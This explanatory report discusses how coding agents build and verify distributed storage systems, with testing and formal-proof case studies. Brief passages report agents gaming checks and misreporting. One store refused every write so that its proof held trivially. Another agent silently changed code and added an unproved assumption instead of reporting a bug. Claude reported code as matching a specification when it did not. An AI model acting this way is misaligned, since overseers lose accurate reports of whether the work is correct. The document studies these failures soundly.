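In the first load test, every request failed. An instance could publish only after receiving a matching result from another, but nothing connected the instances, so each request waited forever. The specification described the messages between instances, and the code could handle them, but no component was responsible for opening the connections. Claude had earlier reported that the code matched the specification, and the unit tests hadn't exposed the problem because each component worked by itself.

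This gap resembles the ones in OSFoundry's Linux tasks, but it was much easier to find because any test with two running instances would have exposed it. Garner had Claude add the connections and then extend the specification to cover when they should open.

After several rounds of tuning, Claude built and ran crash tests that put 400,000 events through four scenarios. It killed the primary instance, the backup, both together, and an instance that was still recovering. The system passed three of the four on the first run. When both instances crashed together, a subtler bug appeared:

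1. Each instance keeps a watermark, a record of how far through the stream of events it has safely processed.
2. After the crash, a recovering instance announced its old watermark before it had finished restoring its data.
3. Other instances trusted the announcement and skipped events that they still needed to process.

Claude found the cause without help and made instances wait until recovery was complete before announcing a watermark. All four scenarios then passed. The diagnosis is more impressive than the 50 minutes of coding, because the bug depends on two crashes and its symptom does little to show which component is at fault.

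The tests still left a lot unexamined. They checked that no stock level fell below zero, which would mean a transfer had happened twice, and that total stock was the same on every instance. If every instance skipped a transfer, both checks would still pass unless the test also compared each warehouse's stock with its expected level. The four scenarios killed instances but didn't cut the network between running ones, which is the fault that led to stale reads in etcd.

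The finished system had about 5,500 lines of production code, and its Allium specification was 50–60% as long. This is close to OSFoundry's ratio and gives some support to Gonzalez's view that detailed specifications take about as much work as code. However, Garner didn't write the Allium by hand, and he credits the specification for the system working. JUXT has an interest in this conclusion because it promotes Allium.

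### A system in daily use at Anthropic

The largest well-documented case is Scion, which stores and tracks Anthropic's code. It replaced Git, the standard tool for this, which was struggling as agents wrote more code. @IT's *1年以内に他社も「もうGitは限界」 1日3万マージに激増のAnthropicが明かす「AIエージェント規模」開発インフラ構築の裏側*, a Japanese trade report, summarizes Anthropic's October 2026 account. The company merged about 2,500 changes a day in May 2026 and more than 30,000 a day in September. Its automatic tests alone fetch copies of the code about 25 million times a day.

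Seven Anthropic engineers used Claude to build Scion in five months and moved the whole company to Scion. In the same period, they also built a code review tool and about six related systems. Anthropic tested Scion with simulations and fuzzing (running a program on large amounts of random input). The engineers now check the purpose of each change without reading every line. They often had to stop Claude from breaking a basic constraint of the design or adding complexity for hypothetical problems.

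Scion's design also avoids some of the difficulties of the nine-machine store. Scion names each piece of stored content by what it contains, so an edited file gets a new name and the old content never changes. Any server can keep a copy without checking whether it is still current. In the nine-machine store, C's copy of x could be out of date because x kept its name when its value changed.

Second Thoughts' *Anthropic's Scion* points out that Scion's data is ultimately stored in Spanner, Google's replicated database, and in a commercial file storage service. The article predicts that most custom software will follow this pattern for some time, partly because a reliable foundation makes it easier to recover data after a bug. Scion is therefore strong evidence that a small team with agents can build and deploy a large service, but weak evidence that agents can build the replicated storage underneath.

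The smaller projects also relied on existing components for part of the work. So did Helix, a streaming service similar to Kafka that Datadog built mainly with Claude Code and Codex.

| System | Existing component | What the component does |
|---|---|---|
| HoloStore | Fjall and raft-engine | Store data and a recovery log on disk |
| Huang's engine | A formally verified log, which Lorch added | Saves entries in memory that keeps its contents without power |
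| JUXT's system | Kafka | Carries the stream of events |
| Helix | Object storage | Holds the data |
| Scion | Spanner and a file storage service | Replicate and hold the data |

A team building the nine-machine store could reasonably use existing components, as engineers often do. But it is hard to tell from the table how well agents would handle the lowest layer, where writing to disk in the wrong order can lose data that the service has already acknowledged.

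### Hundreds of agents and no human review

Amazon has gone further in removing people from the work. AWS Emulator, released in November 2026, imitates Amazon's cloud services on a developer's own computer. According to Help Net Security's *AWS Emulator* (2026), agents wrote all the code, and no engineer reviewed any of it. One group of agents writes tests and checks them against the real services. Another runs the tests on the emulator and reports the differences, and a third fixes them. Hundreds of agents work at once, and Willison (2026) counts 29,684 commits in the first three weeks.

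This arrangement works because the agents can check the emulator against Amazon's real services. They have tens of thousands of confirmed tests and can make more as needed. The emulator also doesn't have to do what makes those services hard to build. It keeps everything in memory and loses it when it stops, and Amazon hasn't tested it under heavy load or over long periods. In this respect, it resembles HoloStore after the first night.

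Matthew Goldberg, the engineer who started the project, had a passable version after 15 minutes and one that colleagues could use by Monday morning. But TechRadar's *A new AWS emulator has been built entirely by AI agents* quotes him as saying that a product fit for customers "still requires serious engineering effort", mainly to build the checks that keep agents within bounds.

Releasing a finished system can be a separate obstacle. In Anthropic's *How Datadog built a “universal machine tool” for Claude Code*, Datadog's Sesh Nalla says that agents could build large parts of a system, but people still had to coordinate its release with tools made for people. This fits Kapoor and colleagues' view that organizations determine the pace, although Datadog responded by building a new environment where agents could do more of that work safely.

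### The missing benchmark

Three successful projects don't show how often such attempts succeed, because nobody knows how many engineers tried something similar and gave up. kellabyte's two failures are known only because the third attempt went better. Developers can also sincerely report success while missing a serious defect. Vagabond Research's *Your LLM Doesn't Write Correct Code. It Writes Plausible Code* examined another developer's AI-written version of SQLite, which had 576,000 lines and passed all its own tests. It took about 20,000 times as long as SQLite to find rows by their key.

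As of December 2026, no published benchmark appears to give many agents the same specification for a replicated store, run each result under hidden faults and report how many lose data. The closest is probably *DDBench* (2026), in which agents repair real distributed systems. In its hardest setting, an agent gets the faulty code, a working build and a description of the symptom, but no explanation of the cause. A hidden test then starts the repaired system, recreates the conditions that triggered the bug and checks whether it recurs. Agents would need this repair skill throughout the life of the nine-machine store, but *DDBench* doesn't test whether they can build such a system, since people designed and built the ones they repair.

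*Inductive Deductive Synthesis* (2026) comes closer to building from scratch. The researchers had Codex, running GPT-5.4, write key-value stores for four consistency guarantees, all weaker than linearizability. For each guarantee, Codex wrote 100 candidates, sometimes from a formal specification and sometimes from one paragraph of prose, and chose the best. The researchers then tested that candidate in a scenario where several clients tried to break the guarantee, and attempted a proof if it passed. This tests whether a store's logic is right, which is a much smaller job than making nine machines keep their data through crashes, membership changes and shard moves.

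## Testing a service under crashes and network faults

Garner's stock-tracking system passed 103 unit tests but skipped events when two of its instances crashed at the same time. Bugs like this depend on the order in which things happen on different machines, and an ordinary test covers very few of the possible orders.

Suppose three processes each take ten steps. Each process keeps its own steps in order, but the steps of different processes can mix in any way. Thirty separate steps have 30! orders, and only one of the 10! arrangements of each process's own steps can occur. The number of possible orders is therefore

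30! / (10!)³ = 5,550,996,791,340,

or about 5.6 trillion. A test that tried a million orders per second would need 64 days to get through them. If one process can also crash and restart once, at any of the 31 points before, between or after the steps, the count rises to about 516 trillion.

Many bugs depend on the order of only a few events. If all orders were equally likely, one process's fifth step would fall between another's fifth and sixth steps about 17% of the time. But an ordinary test on a healthy network produces much the same orders on every run. Engineers have to create unusual inputs, faults and timings to reach the other orders.

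### Random operations and a simple model

Property-based testing runs a program on many random inputs and checks a rule that should hold for all of them. For a key-value store, the rule can be that the store always agrees with a much simpler program, called a reference model. The test works like this:

1. Generate a random sequence of operations, such as puts, gets and restarts.
2. Apply each operation to both the store and the model.
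3. Compare their replies and contents.
4. If they disagree, remove or simplify operations for as long as the failure remains.

Amazon's ShardStore shows what skilled people achieved with this method before coding agents existed. The reference model for its on-disk index is an ordinary in-memory table. The reference models total 450 lines, compared with 44,048 for ShardStore itself. Bornholt and colleagues report running tens of millions of random sequences of operations before every deployment. In one case, step 4 reduced a failing sequence from 61 operations to six, and the data written from 226 kilobytes to two bytes.

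Crashes require a looser rule, because a crash may legitimately erase a write that has not reached the disk. ShardStore tracks whether each write is safely stored. After a simulated crash, the test checks that every write reported as safe is still readable. It also checks that all writes are reported as safe after a clean shutdown, since a store that never reported any write as safe would otherwise pass.

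One bug that these tests found would have been very hard to think of in advance:

1. ShardStore writes a piece of data with the same random identifier at both ends. The last few bytes spill onto a second disk page.
2. A crash erases the second page. This is allowed, because ShardStore has not yet reported the data as safe.
3. After restarting, ShardStore writes new data at the start of the second page and reports it as safe. The new data begins with two fixed marker bytes.
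4. A cleanup task scans the disk. If the lost bytes of the old identifier happened to equal the marker bytes, the old data looks complete. The task then skips over the new data and later discards it.

To test operations that overlap, the engineers used tools that control the order in which steps run. Loom checks every possible order for small pieces of code, while Shuttle randomly samples orders for larger tests, some with more than a million steps. Altogether, the checks kept 16 bugs out of production.

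| Conditions | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No crash, one operation at a time | 5 | Taking a disk out of service and returning it could lose shards. |
| Crashes | 5 | Cleanup could forget data after a crash. |
| Overlapping operations | 6 | Two background tasks could together lose recent index entries. |

This took two experts nine months of full-time work and a third expert three months. ShardStore's regular engineers then took over most of the maintenance.

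The method still left gaps. The team found no effective way to automate tests that combined crashes with overlapping operations. It also didn't test full disks, because a space leak was hard to distinguish from a disk that was too small. A reviewer caught one bug that the tests had missed because they all used a very large cache, so the code for data missing from the cache hardly ever ran. The tests also covered only a single storage node, since other parts of S3 handle replication. In the nine-machine store, similar tests would suit the disk format but would not reveal a stale read from C.

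### Breaking a real cluster

Jepsen tests the whole cluster from outside. It runs the real software on several machines and has clients send random operations while it kills processes, cuts the network or changes the machines' clocks. It records every request and reply, then uses a checker to test whether this history meets the system's stated guarantees.

Jepsen needs no access to a service's source code, and the bugs it finds can also happen in production. Since 2013, it has found lost data, stale reads and other errors in databases, queues and coordination services. But it can't replay a run exactly, and a run that finds no errors doesn't prove that the system is correct.

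Checking the history can also take too long. A linearizability checker builds up a valid order one operation at a time and backs up when a reply doesn't fit. The problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast on every history. *Generalizing and accelerating consistency checking for non-transactional distributed storage systems* (Kotikala, Patel and colleagues, 2026) cites a history of only 252 operations that made Porcupine, the checker used for HoloStore, hang. The history had a read after many overlapping writes, and the checker had to consider many orders of those writes to explain the value returned.

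Herlihy and Wing's result about separate objects lets a checker examine each key on its own, but that doesn't help when many clients use the same key. Using fewer clients makes checking easier but can hide bugs. One of the bugs that Kotikala and colleagues found appeared only with more than ten concurrent clients.

Their solution is to have the system return more information about the order in which it applied operations. Each reply from etcd, for example, includes a revision number that gives the operation's place in the agreed order. The checker can then rule out most arrangements immediately. In the nine-machine store, replies could carry a position in the Raft log. With these hints, checking was up to 370 times faster. For etcd, it took at most 1.87 seconds in the speed tests, while some checks without hints hit the two-minute limit. Adding the hints took fewer than 70 lines of changes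 to each system.

With the extra information, tests of eight storage systems also found six new bugs, five of which existing checkers could not have found. In HoliPaxos, a research system, a change of leader could make the system execute the same write three times. The clients' results still fit a valid order, so the history passed as linearizable. The hints showed that a read had returned the value of a write that came later in the system's own order. With "add one" in place of "set this value", the history failed the ordinary check too. The resent put in the nine-machine store poses the same danger, which a test that only sets values might miss.

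Adding hints requires someone who understands the protocol. A wrong hint might cause a false alarm, but it can't make a non-linearizable history pass, because hints only add requirements.

### Replaying a failure exactly

Deterministic simulation makes rare failures repeatable. The simulator runs all the machines inside one process and supplies their clock, network, disks and random numbers. A single starting number, the seed, determines every random choice, including when messages arrive and which machines crash. If a check fails, running the same code with the same seed reproduces the failure. The simulator can also jump its clock to the next event, so simulating a long wait takes almost no time.

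The developers of FoundationDB, a replicated key-value store, built such a simulator before they built the database. The simulator can also trigger unusual but permitted behavior inside the program, such as an error from an operation that normally succeeds. Developers can mark a condition, such as a full buffer, and count how many runs reach it. A similar count would have shown that ShardStore's tests rarely missed the cache. According to FoundationDB's developers, Apple's CloudKit ran the database for more than 500,000 disk-years without data corruption.

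Exact replay removes much of the uncertainty about whether an agent has fixed a bug that appears once in 10,000 runs. The agent can examine the failing run as often as it needs to. After a fix, though, the program may make different random choices from the same seed, so one passing run doesn't show that the bug is gone. The agent should also try many new seeds.

A simulator can only reproduce the environment as its builders understand it. FoundationDB had several bugs because its developers believed the operating system guaranteed more than it did. Simulation also couldn't reliably find performance problems or test outside libraries. Fault tests outside the simulator found two bugs in ZooKeeper, a coordination service that early versions of FoundationDB relied on. The developers replaced ZooKeeper with their own code, which they could simulate. Simulation still samples only some of the possible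 orders of events, however many seeds the developers run, whereas a proof can cover all of them.

### Giving agents a simulator

Datadog gives the most detailed account of agents using these methods together, though the results are the company's own claims. Claude Code, running Opus 4.5, first wrote redis-rust, a server meant to behave like Redis, in a few hours. The server compiled and passed its tests, but many details were subtly wrong. Keles and colleagues added checks one layer at a time, as they discovered what the existing ones missed.

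They began with a simple table that ran beside the server and compared every reply. It caught basic errors but couldn't test unusual timings, so they added deterministic simulation. To give the simulation rules to check, they wrote formal specifications of how replicas communicate. They also tested linearizability on clusters of one, three and five machines. Finally, they sent redis-rust a copy of a real Redis cluster's live traffic. This showed that redis-rust used eight times as much memory as Redis, which checking its replies could not reveal.

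The engineers wrote down the main rules for Helix, their streaming service, before the agents began. For instance, every acknowledged message had to remain readable, and a change of leader could not lose writes. The simulator then found a serious bug in the write-ahead log, where Helix records changes for recovery. Helix removed data from memory before confirming that it was on disk. When the simulator made the disk fail at that moment, Helix never retried the write, and the data was lost.

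The agents first had to pass 500 simulated runs for each component. That many runs would usually miss a bug that appears once in 10,000 runs. Datadog then increased the total to 10 million runs across all components. If all of those runs exercised the faulty code, the same bug should appear about 1,000 times.

Datadog gives examples of bugs caught but no count of those found and missed. Helix handled about 10,000 messages per second in a staging environment, which is more realistic than a test on a laptop but doesn't show how it would fare in years of production. Jepsen's published analyses include neither Helix nor redis-rust. People also reviewed and strengthened the simulation tests, so the projects don't show that agents could have built adequate tests alone.

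Agents can also use a simulator to work out a design. *The Prompt Is the Platform* (Tornow, 2026) describes how Tornow's company, Resonate, tried to have an agent build a server from an abstract specification. The server, which used the Postgres database, passed basic tests but broke when requests overlapped or when processes or the network failed. The agent succeeded only after a person had led the detailed design.

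For a second server, built on the messaging system NATS, the team asked the agent to design the algorithm in a simulator before writing production code. The simulated store kept every past value of each key, and a read could return any of them along with its version number. A write succeeded only if it included the latest version number. An algorithm might therefore act on an old value and get no sign of the problem until its next write failed.

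The simulator gave the agent a fuller record than the algorithm would have. For example, the algorithm might read that a task was "pending" while the record showed it had already finished. The agent could use the record to find the cause of a failure, but its algorithm had to work without the extra information. Once the simulated version passed its random tests, the agent wrote a detailed specification from it and then the production code.

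This gave the agent a larger role than in Resonate's first attempt, where a person supplied the design. But people were still involved, and the talk includes no count of failed attempts or remaining bugs. The simulator also covered only the parts of NATS that the team chose to model, so more testing might not reveal a wrong assumption about NATS.

*DDBench* provides independent evidence that this kind of information helps. It gave ten models 31 of its hardest bugs, first with only a description of the symptom and then with short extracts from logs and traces or notes on the code. The average pass rate rose from 31% to 50%. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 51.6% to 64.5%, and GPT 5.4 from 41.9% to 67.7%. But accurate output from a failing test could send even a strong model to the wrong part of the system if the symptom appeared far from the cause. *DDBench* excludes any bug for which its researchers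 couldn't build a reliable test, so it may leave out some of the hardest ones.

### When the code and its tests share a mistake

All these methods depend on somebody deciding what counts as correct. Suppose an agent misreads a rule one time in ten. If another agent writes the tests and independently misreads the rule at the same rate, both are wrong in only 1% of cases. If the tests are based on the code instead, both could be wrong in 10% of cases, and every test would still pass.

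Tests tend to follow the code, even when the code is wrong. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, collected faulty programs that five models had written for small Python tasks, then asked the models for tests. Tests written in the same conversation as the faulty code caught about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written in a new conversation from the task description alone.

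Asking the models to reason step by step or question their own tests didn't close the gap. When Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned its tests, it wrote 7,789 of them instead of 4,374, but still caught fewer faults than it did from the description alone. Supplying the description along with the code didn't help either, because the models then relied mainly on the code. Tests in all conditions ran a similar share of the program's lines, usually more than 95%. Many of them triggered the fault but expected the wrong answer. A team that judged agents' tests by their number or coverage would therefore miss the problem.

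The tasks were much simpler than a storage service, and the study used smaller models such as GPT-5 mini. It also selected faults that were relatively hard to detect, so 14% and 25% are not typical detection rates. Still, the better method missed three-quarters of them. Starting a new conversation keeps the model from seeing the faulty code, but it may misunderstand the task in the same way again.

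Some tests that agents write barely check anything. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examined 5,000 attempts by six models to fix problems in existing software. The agents' test files contained far more statements that printed values than checked them. Printing can help an agent understand a bug, but it won't catch the bug if a later change brings it back.

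People make related mistakes. TigerBeetle's *Fuzzer Blind Spots (Meet Jepsen!)* (2025) describes a bug in a financial database that made some searches omit matching records. Four of the company's random testing programs ran searches, but none found the bug. Two could combine search conditions in the necessary way, but their developers had prepared the searches in advance and made each record match exactly one of them, so that the results would be easy to check. Matching records therefore always sat next to each other in the indexes, leaving no gaps for the faulty code to skip. Jepsen exposed the error by generating its own data and comparing the results with its own model. After TigerBeetle switched to random records, random searches and a detailed model, its test reproduced the bug easily.

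An independent model can also be wrong, and two of ShardStore's 16 bugs were in its reference models. A mistake in only the model or only the implementation is fairly easy to notice, because their results differ.

The simplest remedy is to have an agent write the tests from the specification before any code exists, or at least without seeing the code. Another is to have a new agent look for errors. Felsing (2026), in *Finding Bugs using LLMs*, says that the database company Materialize has found bugs this way since February 2026, using a new Claude session to examine each proposed change. Antithesis, which sells simulation testing, argues that such reviewers work from much the same information as the agents that wrote the code, while running the system under faults produces new information. The argument is sound, though it favors the company's product. In April 2026, Antithesis released tools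 that let coding agents run its tests without human help (Antithesis, 2026).

Developers can also hide test data from the agent. *Closing the verification loop, Part 2* (Chen and Nalla) describes how Datadog let agents rewrite a small function that combines measurements. The system ran each new version on real messages the agent had not seen and rejected any version whose output differed from the original's. This also made the speed tests harder to game. But the method worked because the function was narrow and already had a trusted version, which a new storage service lacks.

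For the nine-machine store, an established linearizability checker would provide some of the missing independence, because the people who wrote the checker had no part in writing the store. Rules other than linearizability would still need new tests. Even tests written without seeing the code can miss the same requirement as the code if the specification omits it, such as a limit on how long a shard may stay frozen.

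## Proving that the code meets its specification

Testing can't cover trillions of possible orders of events, but a proof can. In formal verification, people or agents write such a proof in a language that a computer can check. The work has three parts: a specification, an implementation, and a proof that the implementation meets the specification.

### A counter and its proof

A simple example is a counter whose specification has one number, n, which starts at 0. An "add" raises n by 1, and a "read" returns n. The implementation is the program that runs. Suppose it keeps three numbers, a, b and c, so that three processors can count without waiting for one another. An add raises one of the three by 1, and a read returns a + b + c.

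The proof rests on the claim that n = a + b + c:

1. At the start, all four numbers are 0, so the claim holds.
2. If the claim holds before an add, the add raises n by 1 and one of the other numbers by 1, so the claim still holds afterward.
3. Whenever the claim holds, a read returns a + b + c, which equals n.

If each operation happens in a single step, the claim therefore holds after any number of operations in any order, and a read never returns a wrong count. An invariant is a claim that is true at every point a program can reach. With the right invariant, the rest of a proof can be fairly routine. For the nine-machine store, the invariant would have to cover every replica's log and every message in transit, so it would be much harder to find.

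A proof assistant, such as Lean or Rocq (formerly Coq), checks each step, even in an unfinished proof. In Rocq, an author can mark an unproved claim "Admitted", and Rocq then treats it as true. An agent could admit step 2, confirm that everything else follows from it, and prove it later. The proof is complete only when no admitted claims are left.

*Inductive Deductive Synthesis* gives an example in which this process exposes a bug. An agent must write a function that checks whether every number in a list is below a limit. Its first version skips any number that is too large. This compiles, but the agent can't complete the proof, because the function would return "true" for a list containing only 5 and a limit of 3. The agent changes the function to return "false" as soon as it reaches a number that is too large, and can then complete the proof.

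### Seven specifications for a key-value store

The paper is mainly about IDS, a system that writes distributed key-value stores together with Rocq proofs of their correctness. The researchers gave it seven formal specifications, one from an earlier project called Chapar and six that they wrote with an expert. Codex with GPT-5.4 and Claude Code with Opus 4.6 got the same task and budget. Each made three attempts at each specification.

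| Guarantee | What it means | Codex | Claude Code | IDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read your writes | Clients see their own latest write or a newer one. | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Monotonic writes | Each client's writes take effect in order. | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Both of the above | | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Monotonic reads | Clients never see older data than they have already seen. | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Causal consistency (Chapar) | Clients who see an effect can also see its cause. | 0 | 0 | 3 |
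| Causal consistency (new version) | As above | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Labeled causal consistency | As above, but only for topics the client follows | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Codex and Claude Code each solved two of the seven specifications and IDS solved all seven, where "solved" means that at least two attempts succeeded. IDS averaged about 6.9 hours and $106 per specification. It mainly ran on Codex with GPT-5.4, so its advantage over plain Codex came from the harness, not a better model.

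The paper estimates that IDS completed the Chapar proof about 200 times faster than experts, in 10 hours instead of 9 to 12 months. That probably overstates the gain, because IDS started from Chapar's finished specification and GPT-5.4 may have seen the published proof in training. The six new specifications are better evidence.

### Letting the proof change the code

IDS works in small steps. In each one, an agent adds code, proves a claim, or splits a claim into smaller ones, and then runs Rocq. If Rocq reports an error, the agent repairs the step or returns to an earlier version. When progress stops, a separate model session suggests intermediate claims that might help. If the agent is still stuck, another session reads the record of failed designs and proposes a different one.

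When IDS redesigns a system, it often changes how the system stores data. In Chapar's version of causal consistency, a replica may apply a write from another replica only after it has seen everything the write depends on. IDS first stored each replica's state as one large object, and the agent got stuck trying to prove this rule because it had to reason about every key and message together. IDS then gave each key its own entry, which recorded the value's sender and dependencies. This split the proof into small cases that the agent could finish.

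Codex and Claude Code kept the layout suggested by the specification and got stuck on the same cases. When IDS had to settle on its code before starting the proof, it succeeded in 4 of 21 attempts, compared with 20 of 21 for the full system. Detailed feedback mattered even more, as IDS succeeded in only 1 of 21 attempts when it saw only "accepted" or "rejected" instead of Rocq's error messages.

The researchers also tried leaving the proof until the end. For each of four guarantees, they had Codex pick the best of 100 candidate stores, and each set of 100 cost between $26 and $48. IDS attempted a proof only for stores that upheld the guarantee in a scenario designed to break it.

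| Guarantee | From the formal specification | From prose |
|---|---|---|
| Read your writes | Proved correct | Passed the scenario, no proof found |
| Monotonic writes | Passed the scenario, no proof found | Passed the scenario, no proof found |
| Monotonic reads | Failed the scenario | Failed the scenario |
| Causal consistency | Failed the scenario | Failed the scenario |

The paper reports this as one success in four from the formal specification and none in four from prose. But failing to find a proof within the budget doesn't show that the code is wrong. Four of the eight stores definitely broke their guarantee, but another three have no proof and may still be correct. The test still shows that choosing the best of many candidates is a poor substitute for a proof on the harder guarantees, because Codex picked a faulty store every time.

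All seven guarantees are weaker than linearizability, and the specifications leave out membership changes and recovery from faults.

### Newer models and longer proofs

Models newer than GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 have done much more. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan and Kan, 2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7 lemmas, or intermediate claims, from verified software projects. The model proved every one it was given without help from a Coq expert, including all 318 in a library where earlier AI provers had proved barely one in eight.

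Whole projects are harder to verify than single lemmas. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 43 software projects translated into Lean. The agents had 90 minutes to write the missing functions and prove that they met every specification. GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting completed 27 projects and Claude Opus 4.8 completed eight, though Opus was often still writing proofs when time ran out. GPT-5.5 proved 87.3% of the individual specifications. Those it missed tended to come in groups that depended on the same few invariants, which it hadn't found.

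The agents in *Vero* also rarely changed their code to make it easier to verify, which had helped IDS. They settled on their code early and kept working on the proof. In five cases, an agent replaced a difficult algorithm with a simpler one, and these agents then proved all 250 specifications. The same agents proved only 201 with the original algorithms. However, the simpler code was less efficient, which could be a serious drawback for a storage service.

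The programs in *Vero* were mostly short, and GPT-5.5 typically wrote about 65 lines of code and 1,000 lines of proof. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) directed Claude Code agents in verifying a far larger program, xv6, the teaching operating system that OSFoundry's agents rebuilt. Its kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly code, and the finished Rocq development has about 1.6 million lines. The work took 102 days. The proof covers several processors running at once, interrupts, and power failures at any moment.

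It also exposed 11 bugs in xv6. In one, a program asked xv6 to write data that lay partly in memory the program couldn't use. xv6 copied the valid part into its cached copy of the disk block and reported an error, but didn't record the change in its log. Reads returned the new data until xv6 reused that part of the cache, then returned the old data again.

Agents can write long machine-checked proofs, but this one still needed a lot of human help. Kaashoek and Zeldovich wrote prompts that totaled about three times the length of their paper. They found agents good at completing proofs but bad at choosing abstractions. When verifying the file system, for example, the agents reasoned about the raw contents of disk blocks, and their specifications became too long and fragile to work with. The agents could finish only after the researchers made them describe the disk in terms of files and directories.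 People also had to work out most of the invariants for concurrent processes.

Several times, an agent spent days adding lemmas without getting closer to a proof. The researchers concluded that they hadn't fully understood the problem they had set. They discarded the work and restarted with a more precise goal, and three parts of the project took three attempts. In another case, an agent made no progress for two days, until two other agents reviewed its design in about ten rounds over a few hours. It then finished the proof in about two hours. So other agents can supply some of the judgment, but the project mostly supports the view that expert judgment is the bottleneck.

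### Proving the wrong thing

A statement about a storage system can be nearly as long as the system itself, whereas many mathematical theorems take only a few lines to state and mathematicians agree on what they mean. The theorem that xv6's file system stays consistent depends on 4,035 lines of definitions, not counting more than 21,000 lines from the official model of the processor. Of the 4,035 lines, 994 describe the conclusion and nearly all the rest describe memory and devices. Nobody has to read the 1.6 million lines of proof, because Rocq checks them. But if the definitions are wrong, the theorem may be true and still not mean what people think it means.

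Agents can make this worse by finding an easy way to satisfy a specification. In one IDS run, an agent produced a store that refused every write. The theorem still held, because a store that accepts nothing can't break a rule about what it accepts. A separate audit caught this. In the xv6 project, a bug prevented an agent from proving a function correct. Instead of reporting the bug, the agent changed the code and added an unproved assumption.

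An even more serious mistake went unnoticed until near the end of that project. The theorem about crash safety assumed that the computer started with a fresh disk after every crash, so it showed nothing about whether users' files would survive a crash. An agent had noted this in a design document, but the document was full of minor details and the researchers hadn't read all of it. They learned of the problem only when they asked whether all the work was finished.

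Experts make such mistakes without AI, too. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three systems that people had verified by hand. One was IronFleet, which uses Paxos to replicate a service. Its code recognized repeated requests and carried them out only once. The researchers disabled this by changing seven lines, and the proof still passed. IronFleet's developers replied that their definition of linearizability didn't include this guarantee. The builders of the nine-machine store also have to decide whether their specification guarantees that a resent put is carried out only once.

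The experiment suggests checking a specification by deliberately breaking an important feature. If the proof still passes, the specification probably doesn't require that feature. Agents could run many such checks with little effort, but a person may still have to decide which features matter.

### From the model to the running program

Many proofs concern a simplified model of a system rather than the program that serves customers. The Lean proof that Burgelin and colleagues' agents wrote for a new consensus protocol is one example. Such a proof can show that the design is sound, but a programmer or an agent can still make mistakes when turning the design into code. Antithesis' *finding bugs in raft implementations* makes this point about Raft, whose implementations still have bugs even though it has a formal specification.

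MongoDB has a way to look for such differences. Its engineers had written a model of the database's transactions in TLA+, a language for describing how systems behave. The model includes a description of what the transactions need from WiredTiger, the engine that stores data on each machine. As MongoDB's *Towards Model-based Verification of a Key-Value Storage Engine* (2026) explains, the engineers test whether WiredTiger fits that description:

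1. A program works out every state that a small version of the storage model can reach.
2. It finds paths that together cover the whole map of states.
3. It turns each path into a test, which is a series of calls to WiredTiger.
4. It runs the tests and checks that WiredTiger behaves as the model does.

With two keys and two transactions, this produced 87,143 tests, which took about 40 minutes to generate and run. The tests are thorough for such a small model, but they would miss a bug that needs three transactions, and the model covers only part of what WiredTiger can do. The engineers hope that language models will eventually write models of this kind, which would make the method easier to extend.

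Another solution is to prove the program itself correct. IDS writes its stores in Rocq's own language and has Rocq translate them into OCaml, an ordinary programming language. Kaashoek and Zeldovich went further and verified the exact bytes that the processor runs, so the proof would also fail if the compiler made a mistake. However, any change to the source code can change bytes throughout the compiled file. People would probably not want to repair the proofs after every change, but agents did so within several hours each time. For a service that keeps changing, quick repairs may matter as much as the original proof.

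### Disks, networks and memory

Even a proof about the real program relies on assumptions about the environment the program runs in. The proof of the counter treats a, b and c as ordinary numbers that can grow without limit. A computer's numbers have a maximum size, and one that exceeds it may wrap around to a negative value. xv6 had this bug in its count of the links to a file.

Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs in and around the three verified systems, most of them caused by wrong assumptions. The other two systems were Verdi, which uses Raft, and Chapar.

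| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified program to the disk and network | 11 | Verdi erased its old snapshot before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash could lose data. |
| Verification tools | 3 | An interruption could make the tools accept an incorrect program. |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification didn't require repeated requests to take effect only once. |

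Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its servers sent updates by a method that can lose or duplicate messages. A duplicated message could make a server reapply an old write over a newer one, and a lost message could prevent clients from ever seeing a write. IDS tested its stores on a similar network layer, so its proofs need the same scrutiny.

One of Verdi's bugs was in code that Coq had generated from the verified program. When a replica fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the leader ran out of stack memory while listing the requests the replica had missed, and crashed. Each new leader could then crash in the same way until the whole group was down. The list would have been correct, but the proof didn't cover how much memory it took to build.

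These results are also good evidence for verification. The researchers spent more than eight months on the study and searched specifically for mistakes in the protocols, but found none. Mature systems without proofs have many such mistakes. The researchers' testing tools could detect 13 of the 16 bugs by testing only what surrounded the verified code. A team with a verified store could therefore concentrate its fault tests on the disk and network code.

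The study is from 2017, and agents have since made it practical to verify more of what surrounds the code. For instance, the xv6 proof includes a model of the disk, though the model assumes the disk writes each sector, its smallest unit of storage, completely or not at all. Models can also be wrong. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found a bug in the official processor model when they couldn't finish part of their proof.

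### Proving that the store will answer

Most of these proofs are about safety, meaning that the system never does anything wrong. A store that never replies is safe in this sense. Guarantees of progress, which researchers call liveness, are separate and usually harder to prove, and the xv6 proof doesn't include any. Kaashoek and Zeldovich point out that running the system shows that it produces output, but a few runs can't show that it always will.

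A store is replicated so that it can keep making progress when a machine fails. Of the 11 bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found in the connecting code, nine made servers crash or stop responding. IronFleet, whose developers had also set out to prove liveness, had no bugs of this type, but it also had the least unverified code.

Agents have begun to write liveness proofs too. *Hydrozoan* (2026) presents two consensus protocols with AI-generated Lean proofs of both safety and liveness. The proofs are a few thousand lines per protocol. People audited the statements being proved, and Lean checked the proofs. The proofs again apply to a model of the protocols, not a running service.

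A liveness proof for the nine-machine store would need to assume that the network eventually recovers, since no protocol can make progress if messages never arrive. It would also typically show only that the store eventually answers, with no limit on how long that takes. The store could therefore satisfy the theorem and still take an hour to confirm a put, long after its clients had given up.

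## Making the service fast without breaking it

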